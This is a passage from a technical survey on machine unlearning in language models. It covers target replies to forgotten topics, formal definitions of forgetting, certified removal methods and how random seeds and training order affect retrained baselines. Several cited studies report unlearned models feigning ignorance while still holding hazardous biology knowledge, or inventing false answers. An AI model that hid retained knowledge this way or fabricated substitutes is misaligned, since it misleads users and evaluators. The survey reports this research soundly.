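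In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025), Sun, Manakul and colleagues argue that training a model with substitute names adds false knowledge instead of removing true knowledge. They count unlearning as successful when the uncertainty of the model's answers, measured by the entropy −Σ p log p, is about the same as for a model trained without the fact. They think a well-tuned chat model in that state would answer that it does not know. In one of their examples, a model trained with substitute names gave New York City as the birthplace of Benedetto Varchi, a sixteenth-century Italian historian. It also placed the German village of Rantzau in New York State, although it had not been trained to forget Rantzau.

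The researchers' method trains a model to give equal probability to every option in multiple-choice questions about the person. The resulting model declined to answer about 93 percent of open questions. This is weak evidence that ignorance alone makes a model decline, because the researchers adjusted the learning rate until the model declined. Equal probabilities also go further than their definition requires, since a model that never saw data about Desmet should still give Brussels a higher probability than Tokyo.

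Other researchers train the model to give a chosen reply. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) uses 100 ways of saying "I don't know" so that the model does not learn just one phrase. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) uses "No idea" and measures how often the model also refuses questions on related subjects that it should still answer. Of 4,000 replies, 4.2 percent were refusals or repeated fragments of one, but the rate reached 9 percent for questions close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

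Replies trained in this way can be shallow. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) removed hazardous biology from models and asked a follow-up question whenever a model declined. A model that had gone through RMU and then "I don't know" training declined 63 percent of questions at first, but declined both the question and the follow-up only 26 percent of the time. With their own method, which steers the model's representations towards those it has when it declines, the figures were 61 and 45 percent. They also added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions. Models trained with gradient ascent and related methods often chose it, but they chose "I like the weather in California" about as often when it took the same place. The preference disappeared when the researchers varied the option's position, because the models had learned to avoid the first four positions.

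Models that write out their reasoning before answering also need a target for that reasoning. *R-TOFU* (2025) compared a flat "I don't know" in the reasoning with a chain of thought that leads plausibly to uncertainty. The chain of thought got a combined score of 0.60 for forgetting and retained ability, against 0.48 for the flat version. Liao and colleagues extend the idea to ordinary models. For each forget-set text, a stronger model writes an explanation of why the question falls within the subject to be removed, followed by a coherent refusal. Training on these explanations is meant to help the model recognise rewordings and translations that the forget set does not contain. However, a model must still recognise the subject to explain why it is refusing, so this goal differs from behaving as if the model had never seen the data.

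Chen, Wen and colleagues, who work with models that handle both images and text, want a model's replies to agree with its underlying knowledge, which they call "honest ignorance". Their target model replies that it lacks the information, still answers everything else, and neither favours nor systematically avoids the true answer when forced to choose. Their method meets the first two conditions well, but it is doubtful whether it meets the third. On one model, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the people it was meant to forget fell from 49 percent to under 2 percent, well below what guessing would give. Either the model was declining to choose or it had learned to avoid the right answer.

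### Going back to an earlier answer

Sometimes the unwanted data replaced something the model used to get right. A model that never saw the data would then give the earlier answer, rather than admit ignorance or invent something. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) test in *RESTOR* whether unlearning brings the earlier answer back. They started with Llama-3 8B, which correctly answered about 66 percent of 1,051 questions about 50 famous people. They then trained it on 3,000 passages containing false statements, for example that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. In one version, accuracy fell to 46 percent. The unlearning methods received the false passages but no correct facts about these people.

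Negative preference optimization brought accuracy back to 63 percent. Gradient ascent lowered it further, to 35 percent. A third method, which pushes the model's predictions on the false passages away from what they were, left it at 42 percent. The next table covers the questions that the model answered correctly before the false passages and wrongly afterwards.

| Method | Correct answer returned | New wrong answer | False answer unchanged |
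|---|---|---|---|
| Negative preference optimization | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| Pushing predictions away | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| Gradient ascent | 21% | 66% | 12% |

Comparing each model with its state before training on the false passages shows how much gradient ascent and negative preference optimization differ. A test that checked only whether the false answer was gone would miss most of that difference, since gradient ascent would score 88 percent and negative preference optimization 94 percent.

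The methods recovered facts the model had known well, such as a person's citizenship, more often than causes of death or awards. In a harsher test, the researchers replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with those of five of the famous people, so the model was trained on many unrelated false statements about them. Accuracy on those five fell from 67 to 31 percent, and no method raised it by more than two points. Even where the methods succeeded, the conditions were favourable, because the false passages came last in training and changed only a small set of add-on weights, which the unlearning methods then changed again. False statements scattered through years of web pages would probably be harder to undo.

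"I don't know" would be a failure for a question about Mandela, because the model could answer correctly before it was trained on the false data. The model had no earlier answer about Desmet to return to.

### When an open refusal is the better goal

A developer may need a model that refuses openly rather than one that imitates a model that never saw the data. A company that removes instructions for making a weapon has little reason to hide the removal, and a convincing made-up answer could itself do harm. Gu and colleagues asked models about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks, after unlearning had removed such knowledge. One model made up a description of the drug. Gu and colleagues argue that invented substitutes mislead users more than open uncertainty does, and they count them as dishonest even when the forgetting has worked. With an open refusal, the user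 knows to look elsewhere. A refusal is also easier to check against a written policy, the standard that Yoon and colleagues prefer for safety work.

The same reasoning applies to much copyrighted material. If asked for the first page of a novel, a model retrained without that novel might make up a page and attribute it to the novelist. A model that declines to recite the page but will discuss the book serves both the novelist and the reader better. But it would not satisfy a novelist who objects to the use of the book in training.

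Refusals can hide knowledge the model still has, which is the main objection to them. Gu and colleagues found that a model trained to say "I don't know" about hazardous biology still scored well on multiple-choice questions about it. But a model can also keep the knowledge while learning to feign ignorance or make up answers, so developers have reason to test for leftover knowledge whichever reply they choose.

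The case for imitating ignorance is strongest in privacy, because a model that refuses to discuss one particular person reveals that there was something to remove. Making up an answer is a poor alternative because it can spread false claims about a real person. The best reply is usually "I don't know", given in the same way as for other people the model has no data on, so that the removed name does not stand out. This is difficult when the person remains in the retain set for other reasons. A model that can describe a footballer's whole career but answers "I don't know" to questions about the player's medical history will look suspicious unless it gives the same answer for every other footballer.

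## Defining "as if never trained on it" mathematically

Researchers have defined "as if it had never seen the data" mathematically in several ways. The strictest definition requires an unlearning method to produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining without the data would. The loosest requires only that a model stop giving a particular answer. A method can satisfy one definition and fail another, so a claim that a model has unlearned something is hard to judge until the developer says which definition applies.

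A(D) is the original model, trained on all the data D, and A(D∖S) is the model retrained without the forget set S. The unlearning method U takes the original model, the forget set and the training data, and returns the unlearned model U(A(D), S, D).

### Equal distributions over models

Exact unlearning requires the same distribution of models as retraining, not the same model. Ginart and colleagues write this as an equation:

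U(A(D), S, D) =ᵈ A(D∖S)

The symbol =ᵈ means that both sides have the same distribution. For any set M of possible models, the unlearned model must be exactly as likely to fall in M as the retrained model. For example, M could contain every model that answers "Brussels" when asked where Evelyn Desmet, the invented author, was born. If 2 percent of retraining runs produce such a model, 2 percent of unlearning runs must too.

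The definition applies to an unlearning method, so examining one unlearned model can't establish that the method meets it. Comparing two single models would make the definition either too strict or too weak. If the weights had to be identical, even retraining would fail when repeated with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. If it were enough that retraining could have produced the unlearned model with some seed, a method could routinely return a model that retraining produces once in a billion runs. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) attributes this weaker criterion to the work on SISA. Another problem with the criterion is that different training data can give the same weights.

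Some restatements of the definition are easy to misread. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) first requires equal distributions, then gives equal expected losses "for any loss function" as an equivalent condition. The two conditions are equivalent only if "any" covers every possible function of the weights. Suppose retraining always gives a model with a loss of 2, while an unlearning method gives a loss of 1 in half its runs and 3 in the other half. The average loss is 2 in both cases, but the distributions are different.

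Who chooses the forget set, and when, also matters. Ginart and colleagues' basic definition assumes that people choose what to delete without looking at the trained model, and their "robust" version drops that assumption. Someone who asks a chatbot about themselves and then requests deletion needs the robust version. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) shows how the basic version can fail. Some models compare each input with a few "centres", which are training examples picked at random. If the published model reveals the centres, a person can ask to delete only other examples. All the centres then remain, whereas retraining would have picked new ones.

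### Nearly equal distributions

Exact equality is usually too expensive, so most of the theory allows a small difference. The standard way to measure it comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can reveal about one person's data. For every set M of possible models, both of these inequalities must hold:

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ M] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ M] + δ

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ M] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ M] + δ

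ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) allows an additional difference between them. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning. When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so ε = 0.1 lets one probability exceed the other by about a tenth. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) calls a method that provably meets such a bound "certified removal".

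Suppose 2 percent of retrained models and 10 percent of unlearned models give Desmet's birthplace. With δ = 0, the first inequality requires 0.10 ≤ e^ε × 0.02, so ε must be at least ln 5, or about 1.61. With δ = 0.01, it requires 0.09 ≤ e^ε × 0.02, so ε must be at least ln 4.5, or about 1.50. These are lower bounds, because the inequalities must hold for every set of models, and another question might separate the two groups further.

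The second inequality prevents over-forgetting. If 2 percent of retrained models answer "Brussels" but no unlearned model ever does, it becomes 0.02 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, which is false for every ε unless δ is at least 0.02. Ginart and colleagues' approximate definition has only one inequality and no additive term (they use δ for the ratio instead). It limits how much more likely unlearning may be than retraining to produce a given kind of model, so a method whose models never answer "Brussels" would satisfy it on this question. They acknowledge that some models could then come only from retraining, and an observer who saw one would know that unlearning had not produced it.

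A small δ can still allow a serious failure. For example, a method could properly retrain the model 99 times out of 100 and otherwise return the original model unchanged. It would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, even though one person in a hundred would get no removal at all. A company that handles thousands of requests would need a much smaller δ.

### How ε limits a test

The value of ε also limits how well anyone can tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Suppose a tester receives one model, equally likely to be either, and has to say which it is. Let M be the set of models that the tester would call unlearned. Let a be the share of unlearned models in M, which the tester gets right, and b the share of retrained models in M, which are false alarms. The first inequality gives a ≤ e^ε·b + δ. Applying the second to the models outside M gives 1 − b ≤ e^ε·(1 − a) + δ.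 Adding the two and rearranging gives

accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2 ≤ (e^ε + δ) / (e^ε + 1)

This holds for any test, even one with access to all the weights and unlimited computing power. The table shows the limits for δ = 0.

| ε | Highest possible accuracy | Most unlearned models a test can catch with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 1.61 | 83% | 5% |
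| 3 | 95% | 20% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

In the Desmet example, a tester who relies only on the birthplace question would be right 54 percent of the time, the average of 10 percent and 98 percent. Yet the answers to that question alone mean that ε must be at least 1.61, which allows accuracy of up to 83 percent. The two figures differ because most models don't answer "Brussels", so the tester usually learns very little. When a model does give that answer, the odds are five to one that it is an unlearned model, and a tester who guesses so will be right 83 percent of the time. Average accuracy can therefore be close to chance even when a few replies are very revealing.

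A test can show that ε is large but not that it is small, because a better test might find a difference that this one missed. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) describes its unlearned models as indistinguishable from retrained ones on TOFU because a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of measurements, found no significant difference. That result covers only one measurement on a limited number of questions, so it does not put an upper limit on ε.

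The bound also assumes that the tester sees only one model. Someone who kept a copy of the original model can compare it with the unlearned one, and even exact unlearning does not protect against this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed this on simple image classifiers from which they could delete data exactly. A membership inference attack did no better than chance at identifying the deleted images when it used only the new model. When it used both models, it ranked a deleted image above an undeleted one about 95 percent of the time if 250 images had been removed together, and almost always if only one had been removed. Neel and colleagues avoid this problem by adding fresh noise to every model they publish, so that even both models together reveal little about any one person.

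### What stands on each side of the comparison

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, changed the model that serves as the standard. They compare the unlearned model with one that was trained on the retain set and then put through the same unlearning method with an empty request:

U(A(D), S) compared with U(A(D∖S), ∅)

Here ∅ means there is nothing to remove. In this version, the method may also use a small stored summary of the training data, such as an average, but not the data itself.

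The reason for the change is that many methods with proofs add random noise to the weights to hide any remaining influence of the removed data. If the standard is a model fresh from training, as in Guo and colleagues' definition, training must include noise too, and every model loses some accuracy even if nobody asks for a removal. If the comparison model also goes through the removal step, with an empty request, both models receive noise there and the developer can train normally.

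The disadvantage is that the unlearned model no longer has to resemble a retrained one. A method that discards its input and sets every weight to zero gives the same result whether or not the training data included the forget set, so it satisfies Sekhari and colleagues' definition with ε = δ = 0. The resulting model contains no information about the forget set or anything else. The same method would fail Guo and colleagues' definition. Sekhari and colleagues therefore add a separate quality requirement, counting how many examples a method can remove while keeping the model's expected error on new data within 0.01 of the best achievable.

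*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) combines the two versions in one definition. It requires only that some "certifying algorithm" exists that never sees the forget set and whose results are (ε, δ)-close to those of the unlearning method. If that algorithm is ordinary training, this is Guo and colleagues' definition. If it is an unlearning run on an empty request, this is Sekhari and colleagues' version, which the paper mainly uses. Only a certificate based on ordinary training guarantees a model like the retrained one, so anyone reading a certificate needs to know which algorithm it refers to.

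Neel and colleagues' basic definition covers only the model a company publishes. The company could add noise to the published model but privately keep the version without noise as the starting point for the next removal, and that private copy may still reveal the deleted data. Neel and colleagues reserve the term "perfect unlearning" for methods whose saved internal state also meets the bound.

### The link to differential privacy

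A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing any one example barely changes the distribution of the models it produces, in the same (ε, δ) sense. Such a procedure needs no removal step for a single example, because the original model A(D) is already close to A(D∖S). Guo and colleagues make this point, noting that data the model never memorised does not need to be removed.

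An algorithm can support exact deletion without being differentially private. Ginart and colleagues point out that even an algorithm that publishes its entire dataset can do so, since the operator only has to remove a row and publish the rest again. Differential privacy has to protect everyone in the dataset, whereas unlearning concerns only the people who ask for their data to be deleted.

Guo and colleagues note that most differentially private models lose a lot of accuracy in exchange for this broader protection. The guarantee also weakens as the forget set grows. If ε is 0.1 for each question-and-answer pair and δ is 0, ε rises to 2 for removing an author's 20 pairs, which lets a test be right up to 88 percent of the time. The developer therefore has to decide before training how large a group to protect.

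Methods that take the examples to remove as input can do better. For a model with d weights trained on n examples, Sekhari and colleagues show that differential privacy allows roughly n/√d examples to be removed before quality suffers, while their own method allows roughly n/d^¼. With 10,000 weights, and leaving out constant factors, that is one example in 100 for differential privacy and one in 10 for their method. The proof requires a convex loss, which language models do not have.

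### Comparing predictions, scores and single answers

The remaining definitions drop the comparison of distributions and look at what a model outputs. Retrain equivalence asks for a small average distance between the predictions of two models:

average over prompts x of distance(p_u(· | x), p_r(· | x)) ≤ τ

Here p_u(· | x) and p_r(· | x) are the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models give to possible continuations of x, and τ is the tolerance. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses this kind of definition and shows that the order of training can affect whether gradient ascent meets it.

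The choice of prompts matters as much as the tolerance. Suppose the distance runs from 0 to 1 and one prompt in 1,000 concerns Desmet. An unlearned model that still recites everything about her, but otherwise matches the retrained model, would have an average distance of at most 0.001, so it would pass with a tolerance of 0.01. A useful test must therefore measure the distance on the forget set separately.

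Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, relax the goal further by explicitly dropping the (ε, δ) requirement. They choose metrics, such as accuracy, and require the ratio of the unlearned model's average score to the retrained model's to be close to 1 on each metric. This has to hold separately for the forget set, the retain set and general text.

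The same result can look very different depending on which outcome the ratio compares. In the Desmet example, the ratio is 10/2, or 5, for models that state her birthplace, which is a clear failure, but 90/98, or about 0.92, for models that do not, which looks close to a pass.

This definition does not require any change to the model's weights, and Liu, Wang and colleagues' own method makes none. A classifier recognises questions about the removed subject, and the system then corrupts the numerical form of each flagged question before the model processes it. Because the retrained model is normally unavailable, the researchers tune the corruption to an estimate of its score, such as the result of random guessing on a multiple-choice test. Their definition still excludes some crude solutions, such as a fixed template reply to every flagged question, which a model that had never seen the data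 would be very unlikely to give.

The loosest definition evaluates the model's replies without comparing them to a retrained model's. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset et al., 2026) describes a common version in which the reply to a forget-set question should differ as much as possible from the unwanted answer, even when the question is reworded. Replies to other questions should stay similar, and the method should take less compute than retraining.

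Zaradoukas and colleagues define this goal so that a program can check it. They compile 50 descriptive terms for each subject, and during training a reply earns a reward of 1 if it contains none of them and 0 otherwise. They also require the model's loss on retained and new text to stay close to the original model's. This condition conflicts with retraining when the forget set helps the model a lot with other material, because a model retrained without that set would do worse on that material than the original.

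### Which definitions imply which

| Definition | Does exact unlearning guarantee it? | Can a model that still contains the data meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal distributions | Yes, it is the same thing | No |
| (ε, δ)-closeness to retraining | Yes | Rarely, if ε and δ are small |
| Retrain equivalence | Only if τ allows for differences between seeds | Yes |
| Agreement on chosen metrics | Yes, on average over many runs | Yes |
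| A different answer from the unwanted one | No | Yes |

If two distributions of weights are close, so are the distributions of anything that depends on the weights. For any set of outputs, such as all replies that contain "Brussels", let M be the set of models that produce them. The definition applies to every set of models, including M, so the same ε and δ apply to the outputs. Average scores must therefore be close too. For any metric that runs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 keep the two averages within 5 percentage points of each other.

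Retrain equivalence does not follow so directly, because it compares two particular models. A model produced by an exact method will disagree on some prompts with a model retrained using a different seed, just as two retrained models would disagree with each other. If τ is smaller than this disagreement, even a retrained model will fail the test.

Two models can produce the same outputs with different weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove this by construction. They start with a model that has the desired outputs and expand one of its hidden layers to include the original model's internal features, which are connected to the output by weights of zero. The outputs stay the same for every input, so no test of outputs can detect the addition, but anyone who reads the hidden layer can recover whatever the original model's features revealed. Matching metrics is a weaker condition than matching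 outputs, since two models can both score 60 percent while answering different questions correctly.

A small numerical distance between two sets of weights is not enough either. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each training example affects only one weight, and that weight is exactly zero if the example was never in the data. An unlearning method that reduces the weight to 0.001 comes very close to the retrained model, but the nonzero value still shows that the example was there. Methods with proofs therefore add enough random noise that an observer can no longer tell whether a nonzero weight came from the example or from the noise.

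A model can meet the loosest definition without meeting the others, and the reverse is also possible. A model that answers every question about Desmet with gibberish meets the loosest definition, although no retrained model would behave that way. A retrained model can fail it when other documents contain the same information. In the earlier example, 40 documents mention a birthplace, and a model retrained without one of them usually still gives the answer.

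### What the proofs assume

Exact methods exist for several simple models. Ginart and colleagues developed two for k-means, which sorts data into groups around central points. They round each centre to a grid, so removing one example usually leaves the rounded centres unchanged. For each deletion request, the program checks whether any rounded centre would change and retrains only if one would. Their two algorithms handled deletions more than 100 times faster than retraining, on average over six datasets.

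For (ε, δ)-closeness, the early proofs require a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Guo and colleagues' method for linear models has three steps:

1. During training, the developer adds a random term to the loss, which shifts the finished weights unpredictably.
2. When a request arrives, the developer calculates how strongly the removed example pulls on the weights, and uses the curvature of the loss on the remaining data to estimate where the weights would settle without it. The weights then move there in a single jump, w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ, where w* is the old weights, Δ is the example's pull and H is a table of curvatures.
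3. The jump is slightly inaccurate, but the proof limits the error, and the random term from training hides it.

The limit on the error grows with each removal, so after enough requests the developer has to retrain. The size of the table H is a bigger obstacle for large models. H has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need a billion billion entries.

Neel and colleagues use ordinary training steps instead of the jump and then add noise, but their method still requires a convex loss. For such problems, *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) finds that a stricter guarantee adds relatively little computation. The amount of computation depends mainly on the share of data removed and on the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small.

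Neural networks do not have convex losses. Koloskova and colleagues list the assumptions behind earlier proofs that tried to cover neural networks. All require a smooth loss, and most require the developer to know a number that measures how smooth it is. Some also assume that the loss has a single lowest point, which excludes virtually every practical network.

Their own proof makes no assumptions about the loss. The method first shrinks the original weights, if necessary, until their overall length is at most C₀. It then fine-tunes the model on the retain set for T steps, limits the length of each gradient to C₁ and adds random noise after every step. The proof imagines a second run that starts from a model trained only on the retain set and goes through the same steps. None of these steps uses the forget set, so the two runs differ only in their starting points, and each addition of noise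 makes the starting point harder to infer. With learning rate γ and no regularisation, it is enough for the noise to have variance

σ² = 9 · ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

More steps allow less noise per step, provided the learning rate falls accordingly. If γ = C₀/(C₁T), the noise variance per step shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

### How far guarantees reach for language models

Koloskova and colleagues' proof applies in principle to a language model, but the noise would be far larger than the original weights. With the learning rate just given, the combined noise from all the steps moves the weights by about 6·C₀·√(d·ln(1/δ))/ε. For d = 1 billion weights, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this is more than 600,000 times C₀, the greatest length the original weights could have. The developer could then train the noisy model on the retain set for as long as necessary without weakening the guarantee,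 because that training never uses the forget set. But so little of the original model would survive that this would amount to retraining. Other settings change the figure, but the noise still grows with the square root of the number of weights.

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) tries to reduce this damage by adding the noise to one block of weights at a time until all of them are covered. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) extends the definition to models that learn a series of tasks, and finds a conflict between keeping performance on earlier tasks and unlearning efficiently with a guarantee. The survey *SoK* (2026) still treats large deep models in practical use as a barrier to certified unlearning. Prenkaj and colleagues (September 2026) call (ε, δ) certificates impractical for language models and rely on scores instead.

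Exact unlearning has progressed further with language models than certified approximate unlearning has. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) lists two ways to do it, retraining and sharding. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a third, replaying the training run. The developer logs every small batch and saves copies of the model during training. To remove a text, the developer goes back to a copy saved before the text first appeared and repeats the rest of the training without it. *Unlearning at Scale* reports bit-for-bit exact results on three models, the largest with 2.8 billion weights. Because the log fixes every random element of training, the developer can compare two individual models.

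Replay saves little computation when the forget set is spread throughout training. If 20 texts appear at random points, the earliest comes on average about 5 percent of the way through, so the developer has to repeat about 95 percent of the run. If the forget set is a single text near the end, the developer repeats much less. Replay also requires the log, so developers can't use it on models they have already trained without one.

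"The retrained model" also needs a precise description. Replay leaves a text out of its batch and keeps every other text in its original place. A developer who retrained from scratch would normally fill the gap with the next text, which shifts everything after it and produces different weights. *Unlearning at Scale* therefore includes the exact training program in its definition.

Guarantees are much easier to obtain when they cover only a small part of the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues build image classifiers from fixed features and a final layer with an exact formula. Their shortcut matched retraining on all 2,400 deletion requests, up to rounding error. With features designed by hand, the guarantee covered every weight, but the classifier was right on only 49 percent of images in a standard test. With features from a large pretrained network, accuracy rose to 98 percent, but the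 guarantee no longer covered the data used to train that network. A guarantee for a fine-tuned language model has the same limit. It could cover everything the model learned about Desmet, because she appears only in the fine-tuning data, but for a real novelist it would leave out whatever the model learned in pretraining.

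## Whether there is one retrained model to match

Retrain equivalence compares an unlearned model with "the retrained model", but retraining produces different models depending on the random seed and the order of the training stages. Anyone using a retrained model as the standard must therefore specify which one. Four researchers at Princeton have argued that, for a common class of unlearning methods, the order of the stages makes the standard impossible to meet.

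### How much the random seed changes

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models that had the same design and training data but different random seeds, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Early in training the models became more alike, because they were all learning how common each word is. They then became less alike as they began to use context, even though each was getting better at predicting text. The larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as different from one another as they had started.

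The models disagreed most about rare tokens and about nouns, verbs and adjectives. Removal requests usually concern names, places and titles, so the choice of seed probably affects predictions more on the forget set than on ordinary text. Today's models are far larger and may agree more closely, but in *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, still varied greatly in benchmark accuracy from seed to seed.

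Fixing part of the randomness in training reduces the variation between runs only slightly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the final loss of small models trained five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Fine-tuning results also vary between runs. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a Llama model with a billion weights scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness after the same fine-tuning, depending on the seed.

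Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured this variation on a forget set. They taught small models some invented facts, then replayed the same training without the facts to be forgotten. For one model from each of five families, they ran this retraining three times and compared the loss on each forgotten fact. In the median family, the gap between two retrained versions was below 0.93 for nine facts in ten. Loss is a logarithm, so a gap of 0.93 means one version gives about 2.5 times the probability the other does. In the most variable family, the figure was 2.92, a factor of almost 19.

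A tolerance chosen without such measurements can be meaningless. Yang and Yeung first tried fixed thresholds for forgetting, retained knowledge and behaviour after relearning, and the retrained model passed all of them in only 1 of 45 cases. It failed mainly because the thresholds were stricter than the task allowed, not because of random variation. Even the original model, which had trained on the retained facts, failed the retained-knowledge threshold in 41 cases.

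### Comparing many models with many models

One remedy is to compare groups of models. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) proposes training 100 models without the forget set and 100 with it, applying unlearning to the models trained with it, and comparing the two groups' distributions of outputs for each example. This is close to the definition of unlearning as equal distributions, although it compares only outputs. It is practical for small image classifiers but infeasible for pretraining a large language model.

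Researchers more often train one original model and run the unlearning method on it several times. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, show why that is not enough. If a tester trains I original models and runs the method J times on each, the variance of the average score is

(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I

where σ²_train is the variance due to the original model's seed and σ²_unlearn the variance due to the method's own randomness. More unlearning runs reduce only the second term. For one image method, the average variances in forget-set accuracy were 38.6 and 22.9. Ten unlearning runs on one original model would leave a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, whereas one run on each of ten original models would leave 2.5.

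This is practical for a fine-tuned language model. Lanyon and colleagues needed about ten minutes to train a Llama model with a billion weights on TOFU. In their image experiments, retrained models also varied less than unlearned ones, so the target may be more stable than the results of the methods meant to match it. Unlearned models can vary widely. In *SUPREME* (2026), one image method's forget-set accuracy averaged 49 points below the retrained model's over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Part of that spread arose because each seed also selected a different forget set.

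Even with the same seed, random batches make the original and retrained models train differently. In *RULER* (2026), a verification score that relied on giving both models the same seed changed sign for three of four unlearning methods when training used random batches instead of the whole dataset at every step. But variation between seeds does not explain every mismatch. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), most of the unlearning methods produced image models that fell outside the range spanned by several retrained models.

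### The same data in a different order

Developers choose the order of training stages, unlike seeds, which are random. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He, Goyal and Arora, October 2025) studies "local" methods, such as the basic forms of gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, which use only gradients from the forget set. These methods need little compute because the amount does not grow with the size of the retained data, but they use no information about how the model was trained.

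Their theorem concerns a linear model with more weights than it needs. Training has two stages, on datasets A and B. Each stage finds the weights θ that minimise

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_old‖²

Here X holds the inputs, y the correct answers and θ_old the weights from the previous stage. The second term keeps the new weights near the old ones, and μ sets how strongly. One model trains on A and then B, the other on B and then A. Both then undergo the same gradient ascent on a forget set of k examples, with inputs X_U and step size η. The proof follows the difference Δ between their weights:

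1. The two models start with different weights. If the data come from continuous distributions, the chance that the difference has no effect on the forget examples is zero.
2. Each step of gradient ascent multiplies the difference by the same matrix, so after t steps Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗΔ₀, where M = (2η/k)X_UᵀX_U. The correct answers for the forget set are the same for both models, so they cancel.
3. The difference has two parts. The part that affects predictions on the forget examples grows at every step, and the rest stays as it was.
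4. After t steps, the growing part is at least (1 + ρ)ᵗ times its original size. The number ρ is a weighted average of M's growth rates and is always positive.
5. A test set with at least k examples, drawn from a continuous distribution, will reveal this growth. After enough steps, the average squared distance between the two models' predictions is at least a constant times (1 + ρ)²ᵗ.
6. If both models were within a tolerance τ of the same retrained model, measured by squared distance, they would be within 4τ of each other. The growing distance eventually exceeds 4τ, so at least one model must fail.

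A model with a single weight, θ, illustrates this growth. If the forget example has input 1 and correct answer 1, the prediction is θ and the loss is (θ − 1)². With a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent replaces θ with θ + 0.2(θ − 1), which multiplies the distance from the correct answer by 1.2. The gap between any two models therefore also grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step. If one order of training gives θ = 0.80 and the other gives 0.85, the gap of 0.05 grows to 0.05 × 1.2²⁰, or about 1.9, after 20 steps.

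### Four orderings of the same four datasets

The theorem covers linear models, and the effect it predicts may take many steps to appear, so Yu and colleagues tested whether the order of training stages matters early in the unlearning of language models. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 billion to 14 billion weights, in four stages: following instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set. They placed that stage first, second, third or last and kept the other three in the same order. They then made every model unlearn the refusals with gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and a simpler variant of it called SimNPO.

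The forget score is the fall in the average log probability of the trained refusal and 20 similar phrases. The table gives the scores after one pass of gradient ascent through the forget set.

| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
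| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

On this scale, 7.89 means refusals became about 2,700 times less likely, and 0.18 means they became about 1.2 times less likely. The negative score means they became more likely. The columns are not comparable, partly because unlearning used a lower learning rate for the two largest models.

Refusals were hardest to remove when the model had only just learned them, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. With gradient ascent, the last position had the lowest score for all five models, which would happen about one time in a thousand if order made no difference. Across all three methods, the last position had the lowest score in 13 of 15 comparisons. This may be because the learning rate falls at the end of each stage, which may leave the model especially well fitted to whatever it learned last.

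The side effects also depended on the order. After gradient ascent, Qwen 14B's accuracy on mathematics problems ranged from 6 percentage points higher to more than 22 lower. Llama 13B's accuracy rose under every ordering, by 12 to 36 points. The "over 20%" in the paper's abstract is therefore a spread between orderings and does not mean that every model lost accuracy.

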